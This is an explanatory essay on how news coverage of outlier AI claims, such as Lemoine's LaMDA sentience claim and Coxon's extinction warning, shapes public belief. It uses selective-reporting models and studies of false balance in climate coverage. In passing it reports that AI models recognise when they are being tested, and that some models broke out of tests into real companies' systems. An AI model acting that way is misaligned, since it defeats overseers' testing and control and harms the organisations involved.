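# How news coverage of outlier claims shapes public and policy beliefs about frontier AI

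## What counts as an outlier claim about AI, and how does it reach the public?

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Newspapers and broadcasters carried both statements far beyond the industry. Critics of such coverage think it misinforms the public and distracts governments, while its defenders think that ignoring an insider's warning would be worse. Judging between these views requires a few definitions.

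Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. An insider is someone who works or has worked at one of those companies, or who helped found the field. An outlier claim is one that is far from the centre of expert opinion when it is made, whether or not it is true.

Expert opinion on Lemoine's claim was easy to establish. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that well-known AI researchers, who normally disagree with one another, almost all agreed that LaMDA felt nothing. It is harder to tell how far Coxon's claim is from expert opinion. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified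 humans losing control of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports those numbers alongside an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His claim is stronger because the survey question had no deadline, but the estimates are not far apart. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, by contrast, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. On these figures, the claim that there is some chance of extinction is near the middle of expert opinion, and it becomes an outlier when it includes a high probability or a near date.

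Whether a claim counts as an outlier also depends on whether it is compared with expert opinion or with what sounds normal in politics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that AI researchers talked about extinction for years while the subject stayed largely absent from the US Senate.

### Witness, forecast and mind claims

A witness claim is an insider's report of something seen or heard at work. Others can check it against documents, computer logs or colleagues' accounts. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that AI models now routinely recognise when their developers are testing them, and test records can show whether he is right. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so. His report of what he had seen is a witness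 claim that favours the company, while his fear is a prediction.

A forecast claim states how likely a future event is, and no document can confirm it. Waiting to see what happens can also provide little evidence. Suppose an insider gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a sceptic gives 1%. If humanity survives the ten years, that favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the sceptic gave survival a 99% chance and the insider gave it 90%. If humanity goes extinct, that favours the insider, but nobody is left to compare the forecasts. The other evidence is indirect, such as the forecaster's record on nearer questions, the soundness of each step in the argument, and whether the early signs that the argument predicts appear. Lambert grants that many insiders foresaw AI's capabilities better than he did, but denies that this makes their next forecast right. He has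 a point, because foreseeing that models will improve is a different skill from foreseeing how improved models will affect the world.

A mind claim is a statement that an AI system is, or may be, conscious or able to feel. Researchers do not agree on what would count as a test of such a claim. LaMDA's replies to Lemoine included statements that it got lonely and feared being turned off, but it had learned from human dialogue, so it would probably have produced such statements whether or not it felt anything. The researcher Margaret Mitchell predicted that people would not agree on machine consciousness "any time soon", according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). A system's internal workings might be better evidence than its words, but only for someone who already accepts a theory of what consciousness requires.

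In practice, one kind of claim often contains another. In his post, Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This is a witness claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and it contains a forecast. Nolan reports that Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, publicly backed him. Their support confirmed that people at the company hold the belief, but not that the belief is true, and a reader who learns that "colleagues confirmed the warning" can easily miss the difference. Lemoine's evidence has the same structure. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the transcript he published, Lemoine (2022) explained that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions together and edited their own prompts but never LaMDA's replies. Google could check that against its logs, but not whether LaMDA felt lonely.

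### From a post to a politician

Coxon's resignation shows the route that a claim can take, and who decides at each point whether it goes further.

Coxon was the first to shape what the public saw, because he chose the post's wording and timing. Lambert says Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting on the social platform X. Lambert suspects, without offering proof, that Coxon asked AI safety groups to help spread the post. X's users and ranking software then determined how many people saw it.

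Editors then chose what to print, and their choices make their preferences fairly clear. They like stories about a named person. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter about slowing AI development, but Coxon's resignation drew more attention. Editors also like conflict, which a resignation in protest supplies, and novelty. Axios found the departure striking because Anthropic had a reputation for caution. It built its story around the fact that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, which is some evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right. A claim also gets more attention when it fits an existing story. Kahn thought that Lemoine's case might have drawn much less attention if Google had not already forced out Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team.

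Editors value credentials so much that a source's credentials tend to become exaggerated as a story spreads. The Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but Fortune's headline referred to what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". He had been at Anthropic for four months. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, whereas Nolan describes his work as research into how to train AI models. Both slips are small, but they make him seem a better-placed witness than he was.

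Broadcast producers then chose whom to book. *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026) aired on NPR's *All Things Considered* on 10 September, and ABC's *This Week* interviewed the same researcher three days later. Producers need someone to interview, so this stage favours people, such as a researcher who has resigned, over data such as a survey median.

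On the day of the ABC appearance, the polling firm Public First began asking 2,064 American adults, for Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It also asked whether AI leaders who give such warnings believe them. The pollster chose the wording of the questions and the answer scale. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. These groups form a majority only when all three are added together, and the largest chose "moderate", the mildest of the three answers. Landymore (2026) covered the same poll under a much stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

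Politicians also choose which claims to repeat, and they need an issue that voters already care about and a source that opponents will struggle to dismiss. A day after the post, Senator Bernie Sanders appealed to the authority of "the very people building this technology". Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Lambert guesses that many of the politicians were joining an issue already on the rise. Both senators spoke days before the Politico poll began. Political reaction also feeds back into coverage, because a senator's remark or a poll result gives editors a reason to run the story again.

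### What coverage can do to beliefs

Agenda-setting is the effect of news on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in a 1972 paper. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with how much emphasis the voters' news sources gave each issue. The two rankings nearly matched. This doesn't show whether the news influenced voters or the reverse, because editors also follow their audiences. In the case of AI, a reader might count it among the country's main problems after a week of stories about Coxon, but still regard the warnings as sales talk. Such readers probably exist, since 26% of respondents in the Politico poll said that AI leaders issue these warnings as marketing.

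A writer frames an issue by selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent, which suggests to readers how to interpret it. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) summed up Coxon's views with a comparison to the film *Terminator*. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) led with his statement that nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. The two summaries are compatible, but someone who saw only one would come away with a different sense of urgency from someone who saw only the other.

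An availability cascade occurs when a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the mechanism in 1999. It starts with people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. People who know little about a subject also treat other people's apparent belief as information, and some repeat the belief to avoid disapproval. Each repetition gives the next person more reason to believe or repeat the claim. For example, someone who hears the extinction warning from a colleague, a podcast and a senator may count three independent sources even if all three got it from Coxon's post.

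False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. A programme that gave Lemoine and a single sceptic five minutes each would have suggested that researchers were divided over whether LaMDA was sentient, when nearly all of them thought it was not. False balance is harder to spot in coverage of extinction forecasts, because experts disagree widely. A debate between someone certain of extinction and someone who finds the idea absurd still misleads, because it leaves out researchers who put the probability at 5%.

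### When coverage distorts

None of these effects is a distortion in itself. News is supposed to change minds, and rising worry after a warning may be the correct response to it. A usable test has to compare beliefs with the evidence, and with what people would have believed otherwise. So coverage distorts belief if it leaves people further from what the evidence supports than they would have been without it. Write *e* for the probability that the evidence supports, *b₁* for what people believe after the coverage and *b₀* for what they would have believed without it. Coverage distorts when

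|*b₁* − *e*| > |*b₀* − *e*|.

Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk and people would say 1% without the coverage. Coverage that moves them to 6% makes their estimate more accurate, although it also frightens them, while coverage that moves them to 20% distorts it. The same test applies when editors drop a story about a sound warning and the public stays at 1%, because that decision keeps the public's estimate away from the evidence.

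Both quantities on the right-hand side are hard to determine. Nobody observes *b₀* directly. Experimenters can approximate it by showing an article to a random half of their participants, but comparing polls over time is a much weaker method. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. AI and the politics around it also changed enormously in those years, so we cannot attribute the rise among liberals to coverage without further evidence. The facts can determine *e* for a witness claim. For a forecast, the best substitute is the range of informed estimates, which may itself be wrong. For a mind claim, even that range is unreliable, and the test can do little more than identify people who are more certain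 than anyone has reason to be.

The other form of distortion is attention, money or legislation out of proportion to the risks. In 2022 Gebru argued that the fuss about LaMDA's feelings drew attention away from discussion of the harm that AI systems can do to people. Probability alone is not enough to judge such complaints. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so an unlikely catastrophe can deserve a great deal of attention, if the 1% is sound. But one can check whether coverage of one danger pushes others out of view. At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Three weeks of headlines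 about AI agents had evidently not displaced the older worry about human misuse.

### Why a large audience proves nothing

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. A nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. The case for worrying about AI may have grown stronger between February and September, but we can't tell that from the view counts.

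Reach would be evidence for a claim only if true claims spread further than false ones for reasons connected with their truth. Most of the explanations offered for Coxon's reach are unrelated to whether the claim was true. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which had turned into majority opposition that spring, and to accidents such as which accounts shared the post first. Lambert adds that fear attracts attention, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. All of this would have helped a false warning as much as a true one. The security incidents of that summer, in which AI models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems, are a partial exception, because they both made the audience more receptive and bear on the claim itself. But the evidence in that case is the incidents, and the view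 count adds nothing to it.

View counts also tend to be reported as more than they measure. A view on X records that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views. But the Associated Press wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg at one point treats 100 million accounts as a sign that the public had come round to the subject. Many of those viewers may have disagreed or scrolled past.

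Some of Coxon's critics drew the opposite conclusion, that the scale of the story was a sign of manipulation. Lambert rejects that too, although he thinks the extinction debate is on very poor footing and that the episode was bad for AI. He thinks Coxon acted sincerely and that lining up press and allies before an announcement is normal practice.

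## How can accurate reports of unusual claims mislead readers?

Even if every article about Jacob Coxon's resignation quoted his statement correctly, readers could still have come away with a wrong idea of what AI researchers believe, because editors picked that statement out of thousands of less striking ones. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how far a reader who reasons well can go wrong when the only flaw is the way journalists choose and present events.

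### A model of selective reporting

The model describes a series of events, each with a value *x*. Mohseni and colleagues use examples such as hurricane seasons, where *x* is severity, but *x* could also be how worried an AI researcher is about the technology. The values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is the value that society regards as unremarkable. The true mean may not be zero, because society can be wrong about what is typical.

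A journalist sees each event and applies a fixed rule to decide whether and how to report it. The reader sees only the reports and assumes they are a representative sample. The reader starts with some belief about the mean and spread of events and updates it after each report using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. When the journalist reports everything, the reader ends up with nearly the right mean and spread, so any larger error must come from the journalist's rule.

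Mohseni and colleagues study three rules:

- Hyperbole: the journalist exaggerates, reporting *h* times *x*, where *h* is greater than 1.
- Extremity bias: the journalist reports *x* accurately, but only if it is further than some threshold *e* from the neutral point, so that |*x*| > *e*.
- "Fair" reporting: the journalist pairs each event with the next one from the opposite side of the neutral point, which gives both sides equal space however common each of them is.

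Of these, only hyperbole involves a false report. The damage that the other two can do is easy to calculate for a simple case. Let the true mean be 0.5, so that researchers are on average a little more worried than the public would consider normal, and let *e* be 1. The journalist then ignores 62% of researchers. About 31% have values above 1, and these average 1.64. Another 7% have values below −1, and these average −1.44. The mean of the reports is

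(0.309 × 1.64 − 0.067 × 1.44) / (0.309 + 0.067) ≈ 1.09,

which is more than twice the true figure. Now suppose that the journalist drops the threshold and pairs opposite sides instead. The 69% of researchers above zero average 1.009, and the 31% below zero average −0.641. Each side gets half of the reports, so their mean is (1.009 − 0.641) / 2 ≈ 0.18, about a third of the true figure. Extremity bias makes researchers look far more worried than they are, and pairing makes them look almost unconcerned, though every report is true.

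Readers also get the amount of disagreement wrong, as the same calculation shows for several rules:

| What the journalist does | Mean that readers infer | Standard deviation that readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hyperbole, *h* = 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Extremity bias, *e* = 1 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Fair pairing | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Extremity bias and fair pairing | 0.10 | 1.61 |

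Adding fair pairing to extremity bias changes the mean from 0.59 too high to 0.40 too low, a slight improvement. This fits the general result of Mohseni and colleagues, who ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and found that fair reporting reduced the average error in the mean, but only because it offset hyperbole and extremity bias. Readers then greatly overestimate how much researchers disagree, because the news leaves out everyone in the middle. Hyperbole and extremity bias together push the mean further out than either does alone.

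Much of this error comes from a wrong neutral point. If society correctly regarded 0.5 as normal, and journalists measured extremity from there, the reports would have a mean of exactly 0.5, although readers would still overestimate the spread. In the simulations, the distance between the true mean and the neutral point strongly predicted the size of readers' errors. Mohseni and colleagues point out that this can create a vicious circle, because a public misconception affects what editors consider extreme or fair, and the resulting coverage misleads the public further. AI is a plausible case, because researchers discussed extinction long before politicians did. An editor who assumes that normal researchers never think about extinction will treat a fairly ordinary opinion as sensational and seek "balance" around the wrong midpoint.

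The results get worse when readers have confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits their beliefs and reject evidence that does not. Mohseni and colleagues model this by making readers more likely to ignore a report the further it is from their current estimate. At the strongest setting, readers accept about 32% of reports that are one standard deviation away and less than 5% of those that are two standard deviations away.

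When readers have confirmation bias, extremity bias polarizes them. It leaves a gap in the middle of the reported values and a peak on either side, and readers drift towards the nearer peak. Two readers who start with identical beliefs can end up at opposite extremes, depending on which stories they see first. For example, someone who first hears of several severe cases of a disease may start to dismiss reports of mild ones, and no reports of moderate cases arrive to correct the impression. Fair reporting helps on average when readers accept everything, but here it does harm because it strengthens the weaker peak, and more readers settle there. Of the combinations in the paper, extremity bias, fair reporting and confirmation bias mislead readers most. A televised debate about extinction that leaves out everyone with moderate views comes close to this combination.

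### One mistaken insider among thousands

A single dramatic story can also mislead if it comes from a large enough group. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with true stories about American cardiologists who performed unnecessary operations for money. A profession that large will produce such stories even if nearly all its members are honest. The essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* applies the same reasoning to the whole world. If something has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to a person in a given month, it will happen to about eight people every month.

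The following illustration, including its numbers, is the author's own. Suppose that 5,000 researchers work on frontier AI, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forming a mistaken extreme conviction and going public with it. If they do so independently, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A newspaper would therefore almost certainly have such a story to print even if the conviction were false. The probability of a story if the conviction were true cannot exceed 1, so one story favours the conviction by at most 1.007 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Ten independent stories could favour it by as much as 30 to 1, because the expected number of mistaken researchers is five and the probability of ten or more is only about 0.03.

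These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows the real rate. If it were 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one mistaken story would fall to 0.39, and a single story could be evidence of up to 2.5 to 1. The rate is presumably lower for convictions that are expensive to act on, such as one that leads a researcher to give up valuable shares. The argument also applies only to views that are rare among researchers. When somebody has surveyed the field, as AI Impacts did on extinction risk, the survey is far better evidence of expert opinion than any number of resignations.

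Ten stories are strong evidence only if they are independent. If ten outlets write about the same researcher, the relevant probability is 0.993 again, not 0.03. Readers tend to miss the difference. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested this by giving 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read a single article on each side. The others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. For some of these readers, the optimistic articles cited four different experts, and for the rest they all cited the same expert. Compared with the first group, agreement with the optimistic view was 15 points out of 100 higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one. The difference between those two increases was not statistically significant.

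The result held even among participants who identified every source correctly, so inattention doesn't explain it. It also held when student essays replaced the news articles, although the students lacked the expertise to check what they cited. People did discount repetition when the claim was about something a person could see directly, such as an event. Repetition may therefore increase belief in AI forecasts more than belief in eyewitness claims.

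UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that researchers there replicated the effect and examined one possible reason for it, that people assume even different experts share data or methods. If so, part of the mistake is giving real agreement too little weight. Not everyone makes this mistake. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans judged 60 real claims based on mock social media posts. Most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent, but some found an independent one more persuasive.

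Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, likewise found that many people, but not all, count a retold story as new evidence. An earlier version of their paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013), gives the example of news outlets that rely on the same press agency. Fortune did this when it ran the Associated Press's story about Coxon. Researchers' views may not be independent either. If ten colleagues who share an office and a reading list all adopted the same mistaken argument, their ten resignations, though sincere, would be much weaker evidence than 30 to 1.

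Selecting unusual claims for coverage does not undermine a witness's claim that is backed by documents. Suppose a researcher says a company skipped a required safety test, and publishes the email that ordered staff to skip it. A large workforce makes it likely that somebody will hold a false belief about the company, but not that a genuine email like this will exist when no test was skipped. One such story can therefore settle whether the event occurred, regardless of how many researchers agree with the source. Selection matters only if readers go on to infer how common such events are. For example, records can confirm that an AI model broke out of a test, but readers also need to know how many tests there were to judge how often this happens.

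### Why a well-informed journalist might report doubt

Extremity bias arises because surprising stories attract readers. In the economic explanation offered by *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014), a journalist who knows that the evidence favours one side may still present both as equal because balance protects the journalist's reputation.

In Shapiro's model, a voter has to choose a policy without knowing which of two descriptions of the world is right, and initially considers them equally likely. The scientific evidence either settles the question or leaves it open. Two interest groups want opposite policies. If the evidence supports only one side, the other group can pay a cost *k* to produce a claim that the voter cannot distinguish from a fact, perhaps by funding new research or finding an expert with good credentials. Journalists know what the evidence is, but some are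 "captured", meaning they push one side whatever the facts are, and the voter cannot tell which ones.

Captured journalists always write one-sided reports, so a journalist who correctly reports that the evidence is one-sided looks a little like a captured one. Journalists who report both sides are not suspected. Voters will pay less for future reports from someone they suspect, so a journalist who isn't captured but cares about future income will quote both sides whenever the other side has a claim to quote. The interest groups understand this, so they supply the claim.

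Let *v* be what a group gains when policy moves from the group's worst outcome to its best. A voter who hears that the evidence is mixed will choose a policy halfway between the two, so a group with the facts against it gains about *v*/2 by creating the appearance of doubt. That is worth doing if *k* is less than *v*/2. When almost all journalists behave in the way just described, the voter learns everything the journalist knows if *k* is above that threshold and nothing if it is below. Better science helps less than one might hope, because the more likely the evidence is to be decisive, the more reason the losing side has to create doubt, and the further policy falls short of what the evidence would justify.

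In the model, journalists could reduce this distortion by revealing their political leanings, which many ethics codes forbid. Nobody will suspect that environmental groups have captured a reporter with a long record of voting Republican, so that reporter can safely write that climate change is real. A legal duty to present all sides helps only when false claims are expensive to produce, and makes the distortion worse when they are cheap. The distortion disappears if journalists care about looking honest but not about looking neutral.

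Shapiro's main case is climate change, where American news outlets gave sceptics roughly equal space long after scientists had reached a consensus. He contrasts it with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, where industry had less to lose because substitutes were available for many uses. Industry campaigned against the science at first, but people from universities and government dominated the debate, and the United States soon banned non-essential uses. Polling also fits the model. Americans who read a newspaper every day were 18 percentage points more likely than others to know which party controlled the House of Representatives, but only slightly more likely to say that there was solid evidence of warming. Shapiro considers this evidence only suggestive. He also concedes that the model goes too far in allowing that voters may learn nothing, since the public eventually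 accepted that smoking causes cancer.

Shapiro's model predicts little false balance about whether LaMDA was sentient, because no powerful group stood to gain much by persuading the public that it was. Regulation of frontier AI is more like climate change, because companies and campaigners have a lot at stake and can find well-qualified experts for several positions. But in the model, balance does harm only when the evidence favors one side, and experts are divided about the risk of extinction from AI.

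### Do readers allow for selection?

The reader in Mohseni and colleagues' model never suspects that the journalist is being selective. Real readers might, and one who knew the journalist's exact rule for choosing what to report could correct for it. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows that the same true report can support opposite conclusions under different rules. In its example, a coin is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the reporter had planned to announce those three flips whatever happened, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2³ to 1, a probability of 0.89. If the reporter announces all heads and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 1 to 2⁴, a probability of 0.06.

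*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) tested whether people can correct for selectively reported evidence. Each participant had a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red one, but showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. Participants then guessed the proportion of red balls in the urn and could earn money for a correct answer. An unbiased group should choose 60% about a third of the time. Participants who knew the exact rule did so in 31.3% of guesses. Those who knew only that the computer was hiding some draws chose it in 53.1% of guesses, barely less than the 56.6% among those who knew nothing about hidden draws. All three groups grew more confident as the rounds went on, even though many participants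 were seeing a far higher share of red balls than any of the possible urns would normally produce.

A reminder worked better in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), whose experiment imitated a news source that favours what its audience already believes. Participants estimated the average of six numbers. After they guessed whether the average was above or below 100, a computer showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, but not all of those on the other side. Many participants corrected fully for the missing numbers, many others ignored them completely, and few were consistently in between. A simple prompt to think about the numbers they could not see cut this neglect by about half. The reminder probably worked better than in the other experiment because Enke's participants knew the selection rule, so they had the information they needed to correct for the missing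 numbers.

Other experiments suggest that examples can mislead people who know they are biased. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but still let them shift their beliefs. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence that people also neglect this kind of bias in a game where investors learned from other people's results.

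People who read about AI are mostly in the position of the participants who received the vague warning. They know that news favours the dramatic, but not how many researchers an editor passed over to find the one in the headline. The model's assumption of an unsuspecting reader is therefore too pessimistic about some people and roughly right about many. This also supports Mohseni and colleagues' proposal that journalists who report an extreme event should describe the wider distribution as well, because that gives readers the information they need to correct for this selection.

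### AI does not stay still

The model fits claims about AI less well than it fits hurricane seasons. Researchers influence one another and read the news, so their opinions are not independent. They also choose whether to speak. Even a reader who knew the exact distribution of researchers' worry could still be wrong about how dangerous AI is.

The assumption of a fixed distribution matters most, because AI systems change quickly and an extreme report may be an early sign of change. Suppose the true mean rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The share of events above 2 then rises from 7% to 31%, so a randomly chosen event is 4.6 times as likely to be above 2 after the rise as before it. But an editor who searches fifty events for one above 2 will find one 97% of the time without a rise, and almost always with one. The resulting story is therefore only 1.03 times as likely after a rise, which makes it very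 weak evidence that the mean has changed.

Leaving out the extremes causes the opposite error. If editors dismissed every value above 2 as a fluke, the mean of the remaining reports would rise by 0.63 when the true mean had risen by 1, and readers would underestimate the change. How often extreme reports occur is more informative than any one of them. Three extreme reports in a year can produce headlines as alarming as thirty would, but an increase from three to thirty is evidence that something has changed if the number of researchers and the willingness of editors to publish have stayed the same.

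## What did studies of climate coverage find about false balance?

In the model by Mohseni and colleagues, journalists who give opposite sides equal space mislead readers when one side is much more common than the other. Researchers have looked for this in real newspapers mainly in coverage of climate change. Their best-known finding is that most articles in leading American newspapers in the 1990s treated the cause of global warming as an open question. Many people still cite this as a description of the press today, but it is badly out of date.

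### Four newspapers, 1988 to 2002

The finding comes from Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*. They searched four leading newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for news stories containing the phrase "global warming", excluding editorials, letters and reviews, and found 3,543 from 1988 to 2002. They took about every sixth story in date order, then read and classified the resulting sample of 636. When they classified a set of trial articles separately, they agreed 93% of the time.

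An article counted as balanced if it gave about equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that nature alone could account for it. Of the 340 articles that dealt with causes, 53% were balanced. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered the closest match to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% emphasised doubts about it. Boykoff and Boykoff also classified 367 articles about how to respond to warming. Of these, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures, 11% favoured caution and 11% favoured urgency.

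One of their examples is a *Washington Post* article from 1995, before a United Nations climate conference. It reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country that rising seas could flood, and then quoted Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist at a private weather-forecasting company. Corbyn predicted that by 2000 people would probably see the theory of man-made warming as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". Readers could not tell from the article that most climate scientists agreed with the president.

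In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution. From 1990 onwards, the share of balanced articles was significantly out of line with scientific opinion in every year. Boykoff and Boykoff think this happened because the issue became political and a small group of sceptical spokespeople learned to get into the news. They conclude that balance gave the US government room to delay action, though they deny that the link was a simple chain of cause and effect. Their data cannot establish even this weaker claim, because they counted articles and did not measure what readers or politicians believed.

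Their standard is also too strict for the early years. They took it mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, and treated the consensus as consistent throughout. But in 1990 the IPCC still allowed that the warming observed so far could be largely natural, and only by 1996 was it describing a "discernible" human influence. A reporter who gave both explanations equal weight in 1991 was much closer to expert opinion than one who did so in 2001, but they count both articles as the same failure.

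### Did the public accept the science anyway?

A year after the paper appeared, the journalist John Fleck attacked it on his blog, Inkstain. He cited the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who had pointed out that polls repeatedly showed Americans accepting that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If the public was already convinced, it is hard to see how balanced articles could have held back government action by confusing people.

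Fleck thought Boykoff and Boykoff had made a worse mistake by treating "immediate and mandatory" action as part of the scientific consensus. Scientists can say what will probably happen if emissions continue, but how fast to cut them also depends on costs and on what people value. A reporter who quotes opponents of mandatory cuts is describing a real political debate. This objection is right, so the 78% figure is not evidence of false balance. The objection doesn't apply to the 53% figure, because whether humans are warming the planet is a question about the physical world.

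A reader who taught the paper to students replied in the comments, conceding the point about policy but not the one about polls. In a Fox News poll, 35% of Americans attributed climate change to human behaviour and 24% to a mixture of human and natural causes, while about two in five gave neither answer.

Another problem with the argument from polls is that people can accept that the planet is warming and still think the experts are split. Cook (2016), in *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, describes a public that wrongly thinks scientists disagree a good deal about human-caused warming. So Pielke's polls are good evidence that balance did not stop Americans from accepting climate change, but weak evidence that it did no harm.

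### The decline of the balanced article

*Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) reports that Maxwell Boykoff repeated the count and found that the share of balanced articles in American newspapers fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3% in 2006.

McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, carried out a much larger count, with Boykoff as a co-author. They drew 4,856 articles at random from 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, covering 2005 to 2019. Two people classified each article independently. After the researchers removed those that took no position on the causes of climate change, 2,662 remained:

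- 2,397 (90%) presented humans as the main cause.
- 150 (6%) gave human and natural causes equal weight.
- 113 (4%) denied that humans were the main cause, or that the climate was changing at all.
- 2 blamed humans alone, with no role for natural variation.

The accurate share was lowest in 2010, at 82%, just after hackers released climate researchers' emails in what became known as Climategate. It was highest in 2015, at 96%. Accuracy varied more between newspapers than between years. The *Toronto Star* was accurate in 97% of its articles and Canada's *National Post* in 71%. McAllister and colleagues included letters and opinion pieces, which the 2004 count had left out, so the better result did not come from looking only at careful news reporting. They recommend against blanket statements that false balance dominates climate coverage. Other researchers had cited the 2004 paper 808 times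 since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 contrarians (people who publicly reject the scientific consensus on climate change) with the 386 most-cited climate scientists by searching about 100,000 English-language media articles on climate change for their names. Only 224 of the contrarians had published any research on the subject, so the researchers also compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists.

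| People compared | Articles in all sources (contrarians / scientists) | Articles in 30 mainstream outlets (contrarians / scientists) |
|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | 26,072 / 17,530 | 2,482 / 2,463 |
| 224 in each group, all with published research | 16,670 / 15,896 | 1,619 / 2,235 |

Contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists overall, but almost all of that difference came from blogs and smaller news sites. In mainstream outlets, the two groups' article counts were within 1% of each other. Among people with published research, scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles than contrarians did.

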